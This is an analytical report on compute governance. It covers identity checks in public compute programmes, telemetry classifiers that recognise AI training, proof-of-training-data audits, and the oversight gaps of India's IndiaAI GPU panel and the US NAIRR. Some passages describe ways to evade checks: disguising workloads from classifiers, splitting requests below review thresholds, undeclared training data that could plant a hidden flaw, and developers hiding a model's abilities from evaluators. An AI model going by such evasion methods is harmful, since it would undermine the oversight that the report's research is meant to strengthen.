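Public compute programmes identify their users, but for a different purpose from know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Applicants to India's compute portal log in through DigiLocker, a government service for digital documents, and public computing centres often rely on project leaders to vouch for their teams.

A grant applicant has to prove that it belongs to an eligible group, such as US-based researchers or Indian start-ups, and the allocator usually checks the evidence once. If the allocator gets it wrong, public money goes to somebody who should have paid. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, by contrast, the provider looks for reasons to refuse a customer. It compares names with sanctions lists, searches for undisclosed owners, and keeps monitoring the customer after the contract starts.

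An eligibility check and a risk check can give opposite results for the same applicant. A Canadian bank would fail the eligibility test of NAIRR, the US programme of donated and federal compute, but would pass any sensible risk check. A doctoral student at an American university would pass the eligibility test immediately, but the test gives reviewers little reason to ask whether a foreign company is paying the student for access to the account.

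Grant reviewers read a research proposal, so they learn much more about an applicant's intentions than a cloud company does from an order form. They are weaker at checking ownership and what happens after the award. Under a vendor panel or a credit scheme, each side may also assume that the other has done the screening, the vendor because the government has approved the customer, and the government because the vendor has its own customer checks. Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens. An allocator could reduce the risk by checking owners and sanctions lists itself, for large awards only.

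### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies compete partly on confidentiality, and Egan and Heim expected an industry backlash if a scheme intruded on customers' work. They cited Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI as an example of such a conflict. They argued that a provider can run the scheme on information it already has, without inspecting customers' code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that the EU's data protection law protects individuals and places fewer limits on information about companies.

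This answer works well for usage data but less well for the ownership file, which under Egan and Heim's list would contain people's birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers. Limiting the scheme to very large customers keeps that file small, but somebody still has to secure it.

The objection that identity checks would be too expensive also draws on banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. They reply that a compute scheme would involve a handful of customers and a few wealthy providers, who could use the registries and compliance expertise that banks already rely on. Even as more models cross the threshold, the number of customers would remain tiny compared with the number banks have.

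That reply depends on a high threshold. The 2024 US proposal would have applied identity checks to foreign cloud customers generally, most of whom had nothing to do with AI training, so its costs would have fallen on a much larger group.

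## What can an auditor learn about a training run from the computers it runs on?

An auditor can use identity checks to find out who is renting the machines, but needs records to find out what the customer did with them. The records that are easiest to obtain reveal the least, and those that would show what the resulting model can do usually belong to the developer.

### The ladder of evidence

The table lists the evidence by how much access an auditor needs. Weights are the values of a model's parameters, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training.

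| Evidence | Question it can answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How much compute could the customer have used? | The operator and the payer |
| Scheduler logs | Was it one long job or many short ones? | Whoever runs the scheduler |
| Telemetry | Were the chips training a model? | The operator |
| Code and training data | What did the model learn from, and how? | The developer |
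| Checkpoints | Which model did the run produce, and did it go as declared? | The developer |
| Final weights | What can the model do? | The developer |

*Governing Through the Cloud* drew on interviews with six compute providers and on published privacy policies to establish what providers record. Providers keep billing data, which customers can hardly alter, and measure power draw and traffic between machines to keep the service running. Some also record how hard each chip is working. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code and data, so an auditor who has only the provider's help can get no further than this telemetry. To learn more, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation, or a contract or law that compels it.

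A scheduler is the program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Its log normally lists each job's user, machines, start and end, so it would settle whether an invoice for 737,280 GPU-hours covered one training run or several hundred experiments. On a shared research cluster the centre runs the scheduler. A cloud customer that rents whole machines may run its own, and the provider would then know only that the machines were busy. (This is inferred from how such services usually work.)

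### Recognising training from telemetry

Early research on recognising jobs from telemetry aimed to help computing centres run efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released readings from 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled on an MIT cluster, covering 26 neural network designs. The task was to identify the design from about 60 seconds of GPU readings, such as load, memory use, temperature and power. The best method, a random forest (a combination of the votes of many decision trees), identified 93.0 per cent of samples from the middle of a job correctly. On the first minute of a job, no method did better than about 83 per cent, probably because loading data produces similar readings for every model.

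All the labelled jobs used neural networks, so the challenge could not test whether a classifier can tell AI training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this using nine standard readings, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The runs included training, the use of finished models, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It scored over 99 per cent on undisguised work when trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth. Training is recognisable partly because updating a model's parameters takes extra computation, and so extra energy.

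The readings come through software that the machine's operator controls. This matters less if the auditor is checking a customer on rented machines, because the customer does not control the system that reads the sensors. If the operator is itself under audit, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs chips that protect and sign their readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a way to avoid this problem. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so a fairly simple instrument might be enough, but the auditor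 would need physical access to the machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measuring how long a chip takes to complete set tasks, which gives some indication of use even if the auditor trusts neither the firmware nor the manufacturer's counters.

Users may also try to disguise their work, and both of the 2026 classifiers were less accurate when they did.

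It is uncertain how well these results apply to large runs. The experiments used at most eight GPUs, whereas the example run in the section on counting compute used 1,024. Larger runs may be easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs easier to detect than training on one, because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns. A real run also lasts for weeks and so provides thousands of samples. But the researchers launched the jobs themselves, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warned in 2024 that such experiments use more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations than a commercial provider would see.

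It also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if the provider has to report customers to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of samples of work other than training, or about 300 false alarms for every 10,000 such samples. Averaging over many hours should remove some of these, but not those from a legitimate job that consistently resembles training. A public allocator can decide which flags to follow up by comparing them with the project's application. A flag means little if the project applied to train a language model, but it is a good reason to call a project that applied to simulate the climate.

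### Checking a declared run

A developer that cooperates can describe its run in full, but the auditor then has to check the description. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only small parts of it. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding and records a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, which changes completely if anybody alters the data.
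2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", consisting of the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. At first it gives the inspector only hashes of these.
3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, checking serial numbers, reading the logged hashes and looking for signs of tampering.
4. For each logged hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains the model from one to the next and checks that the result is close to what the developer declared.
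5. If the transcript passes, the inspector can work out from it how much compute the run used and on what data, and can test the resulting model.

The scheme relies on a model's weights being almost unique to the data and settings that produced them. A developer could not plausibly get the same weights from different data or settings, though Shavit leaves the proof of this as an open problem.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to:

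n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit aims for a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run within a year of random inspections, and has each chip log a snapshot every ten days on average. A run of about 10^25 FLOP needs at least 314 H100s working at full capacity for a year. If the owner has 100,000 of these chips, each inspection has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding incriminating evidence, so the inspector needs about 770 inspections a year. By the same formula, a public cluster of 5,000 chips would need only about 37. This 90 per cent chance applies to runs that reach at least twice the compute threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold is not incriminating.

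Shavit's scheme remains a proposal. It needs new firmware, and many chips already in use lack the security features it requires. Shavit also saw no straightforward way to tell training from other work, such as climate modelling, and so expected that some chips would have to be exempt. The 2026 classifiers partly address the difficulty of identifying training.

### Cheaper tests and sealed records

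Retraining segments is expensive, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper tests of a transcript. They call the general aim "proof-of-training-data". Their main test uses the tendency of models to do slightly better on text that they have just learned from:

M = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the declared text)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model's loss on the declared text falls sharply at the checkpoint immediately after it trains on that text, and the improvement then gradually fades, so an auditor can check that each portion of the declared data affected the model at the right time. Another test requires the developer to calculate the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards. Together the new tests use about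 1.3 per cent of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1 per cent of the data, or about 9,600 GPU-hours for the 1,024-chip example.

Choi and colleagues ran these tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to about a billion. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. The tests cannot detect small additions of undeclared data, which could be enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model. They also do not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely, because its training data do not exist until the model generates them.

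*OVIG*, *SciCheck* and *ReplayAudit* (all 2026) return to retraining, with the auditor rerunning parts of the training from checkpoints to which the developer has already committed. In *SciCheck*, the developer commits by publishing a hash of its checkpoints, and a random number generated afterwards determines which segments the auditor will check. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which saves storage because each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. *ReplayAudit* includes a trial on the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, the kind of job that a modest public grant could cover. Of ten randomly drawn steps, the first seven matched and the audit stopped at the eighth, after replaying 34 steps in all.

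If an auditor replays k randomly chosen segments of a training run, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − b)^k, where b is the share of segments that are false. If 5 per cent are false, 60 checks will find one about 95 per cent of the time. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Random replay will therefore usually catch a run that differs widely from its declaration but is likely to miss a brief departure from it.

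An honest replay of a training run ends with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add in different orders. Most schemes accept a result that is close enough. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead made every operation give an identical result on any supported hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way on 48 H100s over 29.5 days. It published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on a single machine, even one with an Apple processor, and many volunteers could together check the whole run.

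Others can use Gensyn's system, but exact reproducibility made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. The example run would need about 3.7 million GPU-hours instead of 737,280. Gensyn's chips also achieved only about 5 per cent of their peak rate, so an auditor who counted compute in the usual way, assuming 40 per cent, would overestimate the run's compute eightfold.

### Undeclared work

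Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replaying a declared run does not rule out an undeclared one. To do that, an auditor has to check that the declared jobs account for all the available compute, and billing records and telemetry can help with this. If the declared runs add up to only 60 per cent of the hours that a project used, the auditor can ask about the rest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran.

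Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, and many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

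Baker and colleagues considered rival states, each using thousands of chips for months. A start-up on subsidised compute is much less able to evade checks, and it usually does not run the machines. A public programme could therefore probably get useful results from simpler checks, such as comparing the scheduler log with the application and asking the team to explain any difference. This judgement is based on the design of the schemes, since nobody appears to have tested any of them in a public programme.

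### From the run to the model

Even a perfect hardware record of a training run cannot show whether the model is dangerous. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. If a group won compute for a climate model and used it to train a model that writes malware, inspecting the training data would probably reveal this, but telemetry could not.

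*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rules should ideally ban dangerous AI development directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly for this to be workable. It therefore uses large training runs as a proxy for dangerous development.

Somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do. An evaluator might measure how well it finds security flaws in software, or whether further training brings out abilities it did not show at first. Choi and colleagues argue that knowing the training data makes such tests more useful, because developers can hide a model's abilities from an evaluator who only sends it questions. An evaluator who knows that the data included many texts on hacking knows to look for hacking ability. Baker and colleagues add that somebody still has to judge whether a low score on a particular test means the risk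 is acceptable.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Weights and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues' tests require the auditor to see both and depend on the auditor to keep them safe, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real transcript onto the cluster, which checks that the hashes match, retrains the chosen segments and runs any tests on the model. The auditor learns the results without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built.

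Other proposals change where the checking happens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would place a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world to record hashes of the traffic. The developer would later have to supply matching data to a secure cluster, but the proposal does not cover the replay or the legal assessment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check the work of companies that fine-tune private models for them. The customer recomputes parts of the work inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden, and compares the results with the company's records. The method works on ordinary hardware because it tolerates small rounding differences.

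Telemetry is less intrusive because it contains no code or text, but it still needs protection. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that detailed readings from individual machines could reveal something about a customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the designs and weights of neural networks from physical signals much like those measured in their own study.

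*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extra processors that would issue verifiable receipts for what each chip computed, an idea that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as still in early design. It also suggests a much simpler method, in which an inspector could read the data in a controlled room under the developer's watch and leave with only what they can remember.

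## What does a government see when it empanels private vendors?

The vendors on a panel hold the usage records, so the government sees only what it has required them to hand over and what applicants reveal about themselves. India's panel is a useful case because IndiaAI, the division of the electronics ministry (MeitY) in charge of it, publishes its prices, application rules and a register of awards. Compute is also the largest item in the IndiaAI Mission's budget. It takes Rs 45.6 billion of the five-year total of Rs 103.7 billion, according to a written answer published by the Parliament of India, more than twice as much as any other item.

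### Getting onto the panel

IndiaAI published its request for empanelment, the tender that sets the terms for joining, on 16 August 2024. Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024) reported that a company had six months from signing to offer at least 1,000 AI chips through its cloud service, each able to perform at least 15 trillion operations per second. An Nvidia H100 is more than sixty times faster than that minimum, so two vendors with the same number of chips could differ greatly in what they could train.

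More than 50 companies attended the pre-bid meeting, and IndiaAI moved the deadline from September to late November, according to its *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. Nineteen companies bid. Officials invited 13 of them to present to a technical committee, the committee passed ten, and officials opened those ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

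Officials compared prices in 30 categories of chip. The company with the lowest price in a category (the L1 price) joined the panel first, and the others could join by agreeing to match it. They had until 12 February to decide, according to CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025). One of them, E2E Networks, told India's National Stock Exchange in *Intimation under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)* (2025) that it was lowest in some categories and could match the price in others. A place on the panel lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill.

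The table gives some of the on-demand prices, in rupees per hour for the whole group of chips. The later prices and the suggested uses come from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026).

| Chips rented together | Lowest bid, January 2025 | Market price quoted then | Portal price, March 2026 | Some uses that IndiaAI suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nvidia L4 | 50 | 221 | 45 | Detecting signatures, translation |
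| 8 Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 1,360 | 11,208 | 1,224 | Training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters |
| 8 Nvidia H100 (PCIe) | 9,966 | 11,208 | 2,008 | Running small models, training speech recognition |
| 8 Nvidia H200 (SXM) | 1,125 | 6,369 | 1,125 | Running large models, searching video |
| 8 AMD MI300X | 1,771 | 2,656 | 1,417 | Training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters |

SXM and PCIe are two ways of fitting a chip into a server, and SXM chips exchange data with each other faster. In January 2025, Rs 10,000 would have bought about 8 GPU-hours on a set of eight PCIe H100s, but about 59 on a set of eight SXM H100s. Readers can therefore tell very little about compute from a subsidy figure in rupees without the chip type and the date. The date matters because prices change as IndiaAI invites new bids every quarter at or below the existing L1 price.

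### Vendors and chips

Ministers told Parliament in July and August 2026 that the panel had 15 vendors. In October Business Standard counted 14, ten from the first round of bidding and four from the second. The official count in July 2025, which the news agency IANS reported in *IndiaAI Mission*, was also 14, so the newspaper may have used an older number.

The number of chips the government has depends on what officials count as having one. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a March answer to Parliament, says that bidders had offered 14,517 chips at L1 prices, against a target of 10,000. The average price was Rs 115 per GPU-hour, roughly $1.30 at the time, and users pay about Rs 65 after the subsidy. By March 2026 the government had "onboarded" 38,231 chips, according to Lokmat Times (2026).

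Not all onboarded chips are running. In June 2025, the government had approved 34,333 chips and vendors had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. *Democratising Compute in India*, by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, found only 15,114 of around 40,000 in use when it was written. To know how much training the panel could host, an overseer needs the installed figure broken down by vendor and chip type, but the replies to Parliament give neither breakdown.

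### One application, from login to payment

A start-up that wants to train a speech model logs in to the compute portal with DigiLocker or one of two other official sign-on systems. It uploads documents to prove that it is eligible, and officials check them. It can then submit a proposal with its technical approach, expected impact and a draft bill based on the published prices.

IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a committee, the PMEC, reviews larger ones. Applicants submit requests between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes the approved list on the 10th of the following month. The start-up must begin using its allocation within 30 days or lose it. It runs its jobs on the vendor's machines, the vendor bills on its normal cycle, and IndiaAI pays the vendor the subsidised share.

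Five thousand GPU-hours is about seven chips running for a month. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it comes to about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 7 per cent of the compute at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. For pre-training, meaning a model's main training run from scratch, that is a sensible threshold below which to leave proposals unread. It is less sensible for fine-tuning, which can change the behaviour of a capable open model in well under 5,000 hours, and the published procedure would not require anyone to read the proposal first.

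The limit also applies to each request. Reaching the EU's 10^23 figure would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, or 14 requests just under the limit. One applicant making one request a month would need more than a year, but 14 colleagues with separate accounts could do it in a month, much as some bank customers split deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. IndiaAI's published answers to applicants do not mention adding up related requests, though this would be easy because every request passes through the same portal.

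Takshashila blames bureaucratic hurdles for the panel's low use and proposes vouchers that developers could spend immediately on any compliant cloud. Its complaint about delay seems fair, since applicants can wait six weeks for an answer. But for large projects, the committee's review is the only step in the published procedure that requires an official to consider what the developer intends to do, so a faster scheme would need to put that check elsewhere.

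### Counting the hours

The public register, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, has columns for the date of each award, the applicant, the organisation, the number and type of chips, the vendor, the user category, the subsidy, the bill of materials, the project's duration and the date by which work must start. These columns supply most of the inputs to the hardware formula, but multiplying the number of chips by the duration gives only an upper limit on GPU-hours.

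Because one register covers the whole panel, a government could use it to detect a developer who split a training run between two vendors, if both parts used subsidised compute and someone added up the usage.

The register has no column for hours used. IndiaAI probably has that information, because the tender committed it to paying for "utilised AI services" up to the approved subsidy, and officials cannot do that without a usage figure from each vendor. Some vendors had connected their systems to the portal soon after its launch, according to Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. In June 2025, officials reviewed those connections and the allocation of GPU time with all the vendors.

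A usage figure that is good enough for billing may still mislead an overseer, because vendors also bid to supply reservations of one, six and twelve months, and the bill for a reservation normally includes idle hours. Some prices also encourage teams to rent more chips than they need. In March 2026 four linked H200s cost Rs 1,020 an hour and eight cost Rs 1,125, so a team that needed four could rent eight for about 10 percent more.

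The published totals are also inconsistent. At the average price, the 9.3 million GPU-hours the government has sanctioned for 237 projects would cost about Rs 1.07 billion in full, but the register lists Rs 13.26 billion in allocated subsidies, about twelve times as much. The choice of chips cannot explain the gap, because even at Rs 323 an hour, the March 2026 price of Nvidia's newer B200, the hours would cost about Rs 3 billion.

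Individual orders point to the same gap. E2E Networks has an order worth about Rs 1.77 billion to supply Gnani AI, which builds speech models. Angel One (2025) puts it at 12,994,560 GPU-hours over 360 days, more than the official total for all 237 projects. IIFL Capital's *E2E Networks wins 88 crore GPU infrastructure contract from IndiaAI* describes another order, worth Rs 880 million, for 1,024 H200s to serve the start-up GAN AI for 12 months, which adds about 9 million GPU-hours. The figure given to Parliament may leave out companies building large models, since ministers list those separately, but ministers do not explain in their replies what it covers.

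The price list makes it possible to check such reports. The L1 price for a 12-month reservation of eight linked H200s was Rs 785 an hour. At that price, Rs 880 million pays for 128 groups of eight for a year, or 1,024 chips. The Gnani order works out to about Rs 136 per GPU-hour, within the range that E2E had bid for H100s.

At 40 per cent utilisation, either order would supply more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company is unlikely to put a whole year's allocation into one training run, and nothing in the public record suggests that either did. Still, the average of 39,000 GPU-hours per project understates what the panel's largest users could do.

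Outsiders know about the Gnani order partly because E2E is a listed company, and securities law requires it to report large orders to the stock exchange. Its *Status Update of Order Received from IndiaAI Mission* (2025) shows that an allocation announced in September had started by early December and would not be fully running until mid-January. The register gives only the deadline for starting. An unlisted vendor would have no duty to publish anything similar.

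### Checking the users

Eligibility is the best-documented part of the process. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible* lists the accepted proofs. A researcher can qualify with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a journal of sufficient standing. A start-up needs recognition from DPIIT, the government department that promotes industry. It must be an Indian company or partnership, at most ten years old, with annual turnover of at most Rs 1 billion. DPIIT usually issues the certificate within two working days.

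None of these criteria covers who owns the start-up. Companies can qualify partly through annual revenue of Rs 5 million or funding of Rs 10 million, so outside investment helps, but they do not have to name their investors. The login would not reveal a hidden foreign owner either, because DigiLocker identifies the person logging in, not whoever controls the company. DPIIT does ask start-ups about their funding, so it may already have some information about ownership.

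The risk is probably limited to a minority of projects. Of the 190 projects the government had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms. But some of those firms hold very large awards.

Central checking has an advantage over an ordinary cloud market, where each provider sets its own standard. If IndiaAI added a question about beneficial owners to the portal, or checked applicants against sanctions lists, the change would cover subsidised users at all 15 vendors. IndiaAI could also compare each application with the customer records that vendors must keep under the CERT-In directions, although no published rule requires it to.

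### Auditing a run

IndiaAI promises applicants that its security measures include "regular audits" but does not say who carries them out, how often, or what they examine. The other measures in the same sentence are lists of approved internet addresses, multi-factor authentication and role-based access controls, so the audits more likely cover the security of the vendors' systems than anyone's training run.

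IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) contains the tender and its four corrigenda (official corrections), which set out the vendors' detailed duties. The ministry's and IndiaAI's summaries, and the press reports, cover price, capacity, contract length and payment. They do not mention scheduler logs, how long a vendor must keep them, or a right for the government to inspect them. Summaries often leave out such clauses, so this is only weak evidence that the tender lacks them. Still, a vendor's duty to keep or hand over logs is unconfirmed, and nothing on the portal warns applicants that anyone might audit a run, so any audit right is unlikely to deter users who have never heard of it.

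IndiaAI has more leverage over the developers of large models. Its call for model proposals offers grants and compute credits in instalments as developers reach agreed milestones, so it could withhold an instalment until a developer hands over its training records or lets an evaluator test a checkpoint. The number of developers is also manageable. The call had attracted 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, and the government had selected 20 by August 2026.

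It is unclear whether milestones work this way in practice. The published criteria for choosing proposals include the team's ability, the data strategy, the schedule, finances, bias mitigation and compliance with India's data protection and IT laws, but not tests for dangerous capabilities. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that applicants keep the intellectual property in their models, and Takshashila notes that the portal does not require users to share models or datasets openly. Unless a developer publishes its model or agrees to give access, the government has no copy to test, even though it paid for much of the training.

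It is also unclear who would do the auditing. In January 2025 the ministry announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, which would work through universities and private partners. Eighteen months later the government was still setting it up, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The Mission's budget for "Safe and Trusted AI" is Rs 205 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the compute budget. The relevant research it supports includes ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that involves citizens in auditing algorithms, and Track-LLM, a project on gaps in the testing of language models, but neither concerns the records of a training run.

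### Selling spare capacity abroad

In October 2026, unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to encourage panel vendors to sell capacity to buyers anywhere at commercial rates. Vendors had asked for this because Indian demand was too weak to keep their chips in use. Foreign buyers would pay more than the L1 price, which the government reserves for the programme's own users.

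None of the portal's checks would naturally apply to these buyers. A company in Brazil or France would have no reason to log in with an Indian digital identity, prove its eligibility or submit a proposal, and its purchase would not appear in the register. The vendor would still have to follow the CERT-In directions and, if it uses US-controlled chips, the American rule of November 2026 on customers with Chinese parent companies. A French firm renting 2,000 H100s would satisfy the American rule, and the Indian government would learn of the rental only by asking the vendor.

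An ordinary Indian cloud company can already sell to foreigners on these terms, so the plan would not leave the government knowing less about those customers than about any others. It would, however, make the panel's records less useful. A subsidised developer could buy extra hours at the commercial rate for the same training run, and the records would then understate the compute used, even if every entry was accurate.

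IndiaAI is in a reasonable position to prevent this because the vendors want its support. It could make that support conditional on vendors reporting every customer, foreign or Indian, that uses more than a certain number of GPU-hours. The officials Business Standard quoted discussed prices and profitability but did not mention such a condition.

They also described a change in how the government buys. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that bidders in the fourth round had complained that short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. In the latest round, for 10,000 new chips, the government intends to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as people apply. If it buys every hour, that comes to 438 million GPU-hours, about 47 times the total it reported to Parliament.

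Buying a block of compute time in advance could strengthen or weaken oversight. As the vendor's direct customer for the whole block, the government could reasonably demand usage reports on all of it. Under the existing arrangement, officials need to know a project's usage before they can pay the bill. But if they paid in advance, the vendor would have its money even if they never counted the hours.

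### Gujarat's version

Gujarat introduced its own scheme in September 2026, built partly on the national panel. According to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026), a state-owned company, Gujarat Informatics Limited, operates and monitors the infrastructure and allocates GPU time to government departments, public institutions and some start-ups. It can buy GPU services from vendors on IndiaAI's panel, and takes a fee of 7 per cent of their cost. Departments, government colleges and start-ups selected through a state competition get the service free, while other start-ups pay the full cost and the fee.

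This arrangement gives an overseer an advantage over the national portal, because one public body handles applications, allocation, monitoring and vendor invoices. The rules also limit departments and other user organisations to approved purposes, so Gujarat Informatics would have the grounds and the records to question usage that did not match an application.

It would have scheduler logs and telemetry for jobs on machines it operates itself, but for jobs on a panel vendor's machines it would have only what the vendor chose or was obliged to supply, much like IndiaAI. The 7 per cent fee gives it a reason to count purchased hours carefully, but also a mild incentive to approve more of them.

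Much of this has not yet been implemented. Gujarat Informatics has not settled the guidelines on eligibility, allocation, charging and monitoring, which the state's science and technology department must approve. The scheme's likely users are mostly public bodies with modest needs, so it may never involve an award as large as Gnani's.

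## What does a government see when it gives out compute credits?

IndiaAI needs a usage figure from each vendor before it can pay the subsidy. When a company donates compute, it sends no bill, so a government could run a donation programme without learning how many hours recipients used. This difference matters for NAIRR, the US programme that began as a pilot in January 2024, because it offers donated capacity, cloud time bought with federal money and federally funded machines through the same application process.

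The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Bruch (2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators (*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*).

### One allocation, from proposal to report

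A university group that wants compute to train a model writes a proposal of at most three pages, covering its scientific goal, the compute and support it needs, and the people involved. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to list every team member, including students, with their affiliations and roles. Everyone must work through a US-based organisation, but only a few restricted sites require citizenship. Applicants must use an institutional email address and name any grant or other funding behind the work. The funding question is the nearest thing on the form to a question about who is backing the applicant, though its main use is probably to show that the project has already passed a review.

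At least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge its fit with the programme's focus areas, the team's readiness and experience, the feasibility of the method, the need for the resources and the justification for the amount. No criterion covers the harm the finished model could do. The pilot's original 2024 instructions told applicants to leave out anything proprietary because staff from several sites would read the proposal, so it may also omit details that an overseer would want.

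Reviewers look closely at the compute estimate. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) warn applicants that a reviewer is "effectively grading a math problem". In one of their model answers, the applicant plans 200 training runs and reports that one run took about 500 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips in earlier work. At 40 per cent utilisation, each run would use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, several hundred times less than the EU's lowest threshold. An overseer who read this proposal would therefore know the size of each planned run before the project began, information that India's public register does not include.

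A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the committee, which can cut a request or move a project elsewhere. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the programme to hide their proposals from the private partners. Results arrive within three months, and the chosen provider then takes one to three weeks to set up the accounts. The group has 12 months to use its allocation.

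The table shows who holds what at each step. The last column is mostly inferred from who controls the accounts, because the programme's public guidance contains little about suspending users.

| Step | Evidence of identity | Evidence of compute | Who could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Institutional email, list of team members | The group's own estimate | The allocations team |
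| Peer review | The project leader's CV | The estimate, checked by reviewers | The reviewers, by scoring it badly |
| Matching | Nothing new | The amount awarded | The committee, and perhaps any provider that declines |
| Onboarding | The provider's own account checks | None yet | The provider |
| Use | Account logins | The provider's logs | The provider, at once; the programme, by asking it |
| Reports | Nothing new | The project leader's account | The programme, by refusing a further award |

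When someone receives access, the provider makes the only check, under its own rules. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, privacy and security arrangements can differ between providers. A group that a strict provider would refuse might therefore get access from another, even though both accept the same award letter.

Small projects of up to three months on a single resource can also use a faster route. Applicants fill in a form, with an optional page of explanation, and hear back within two weeks. Someone still reviews the request, whereas IndiaAI approves small requests automatically.

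### Does anybody add up one project's compute?

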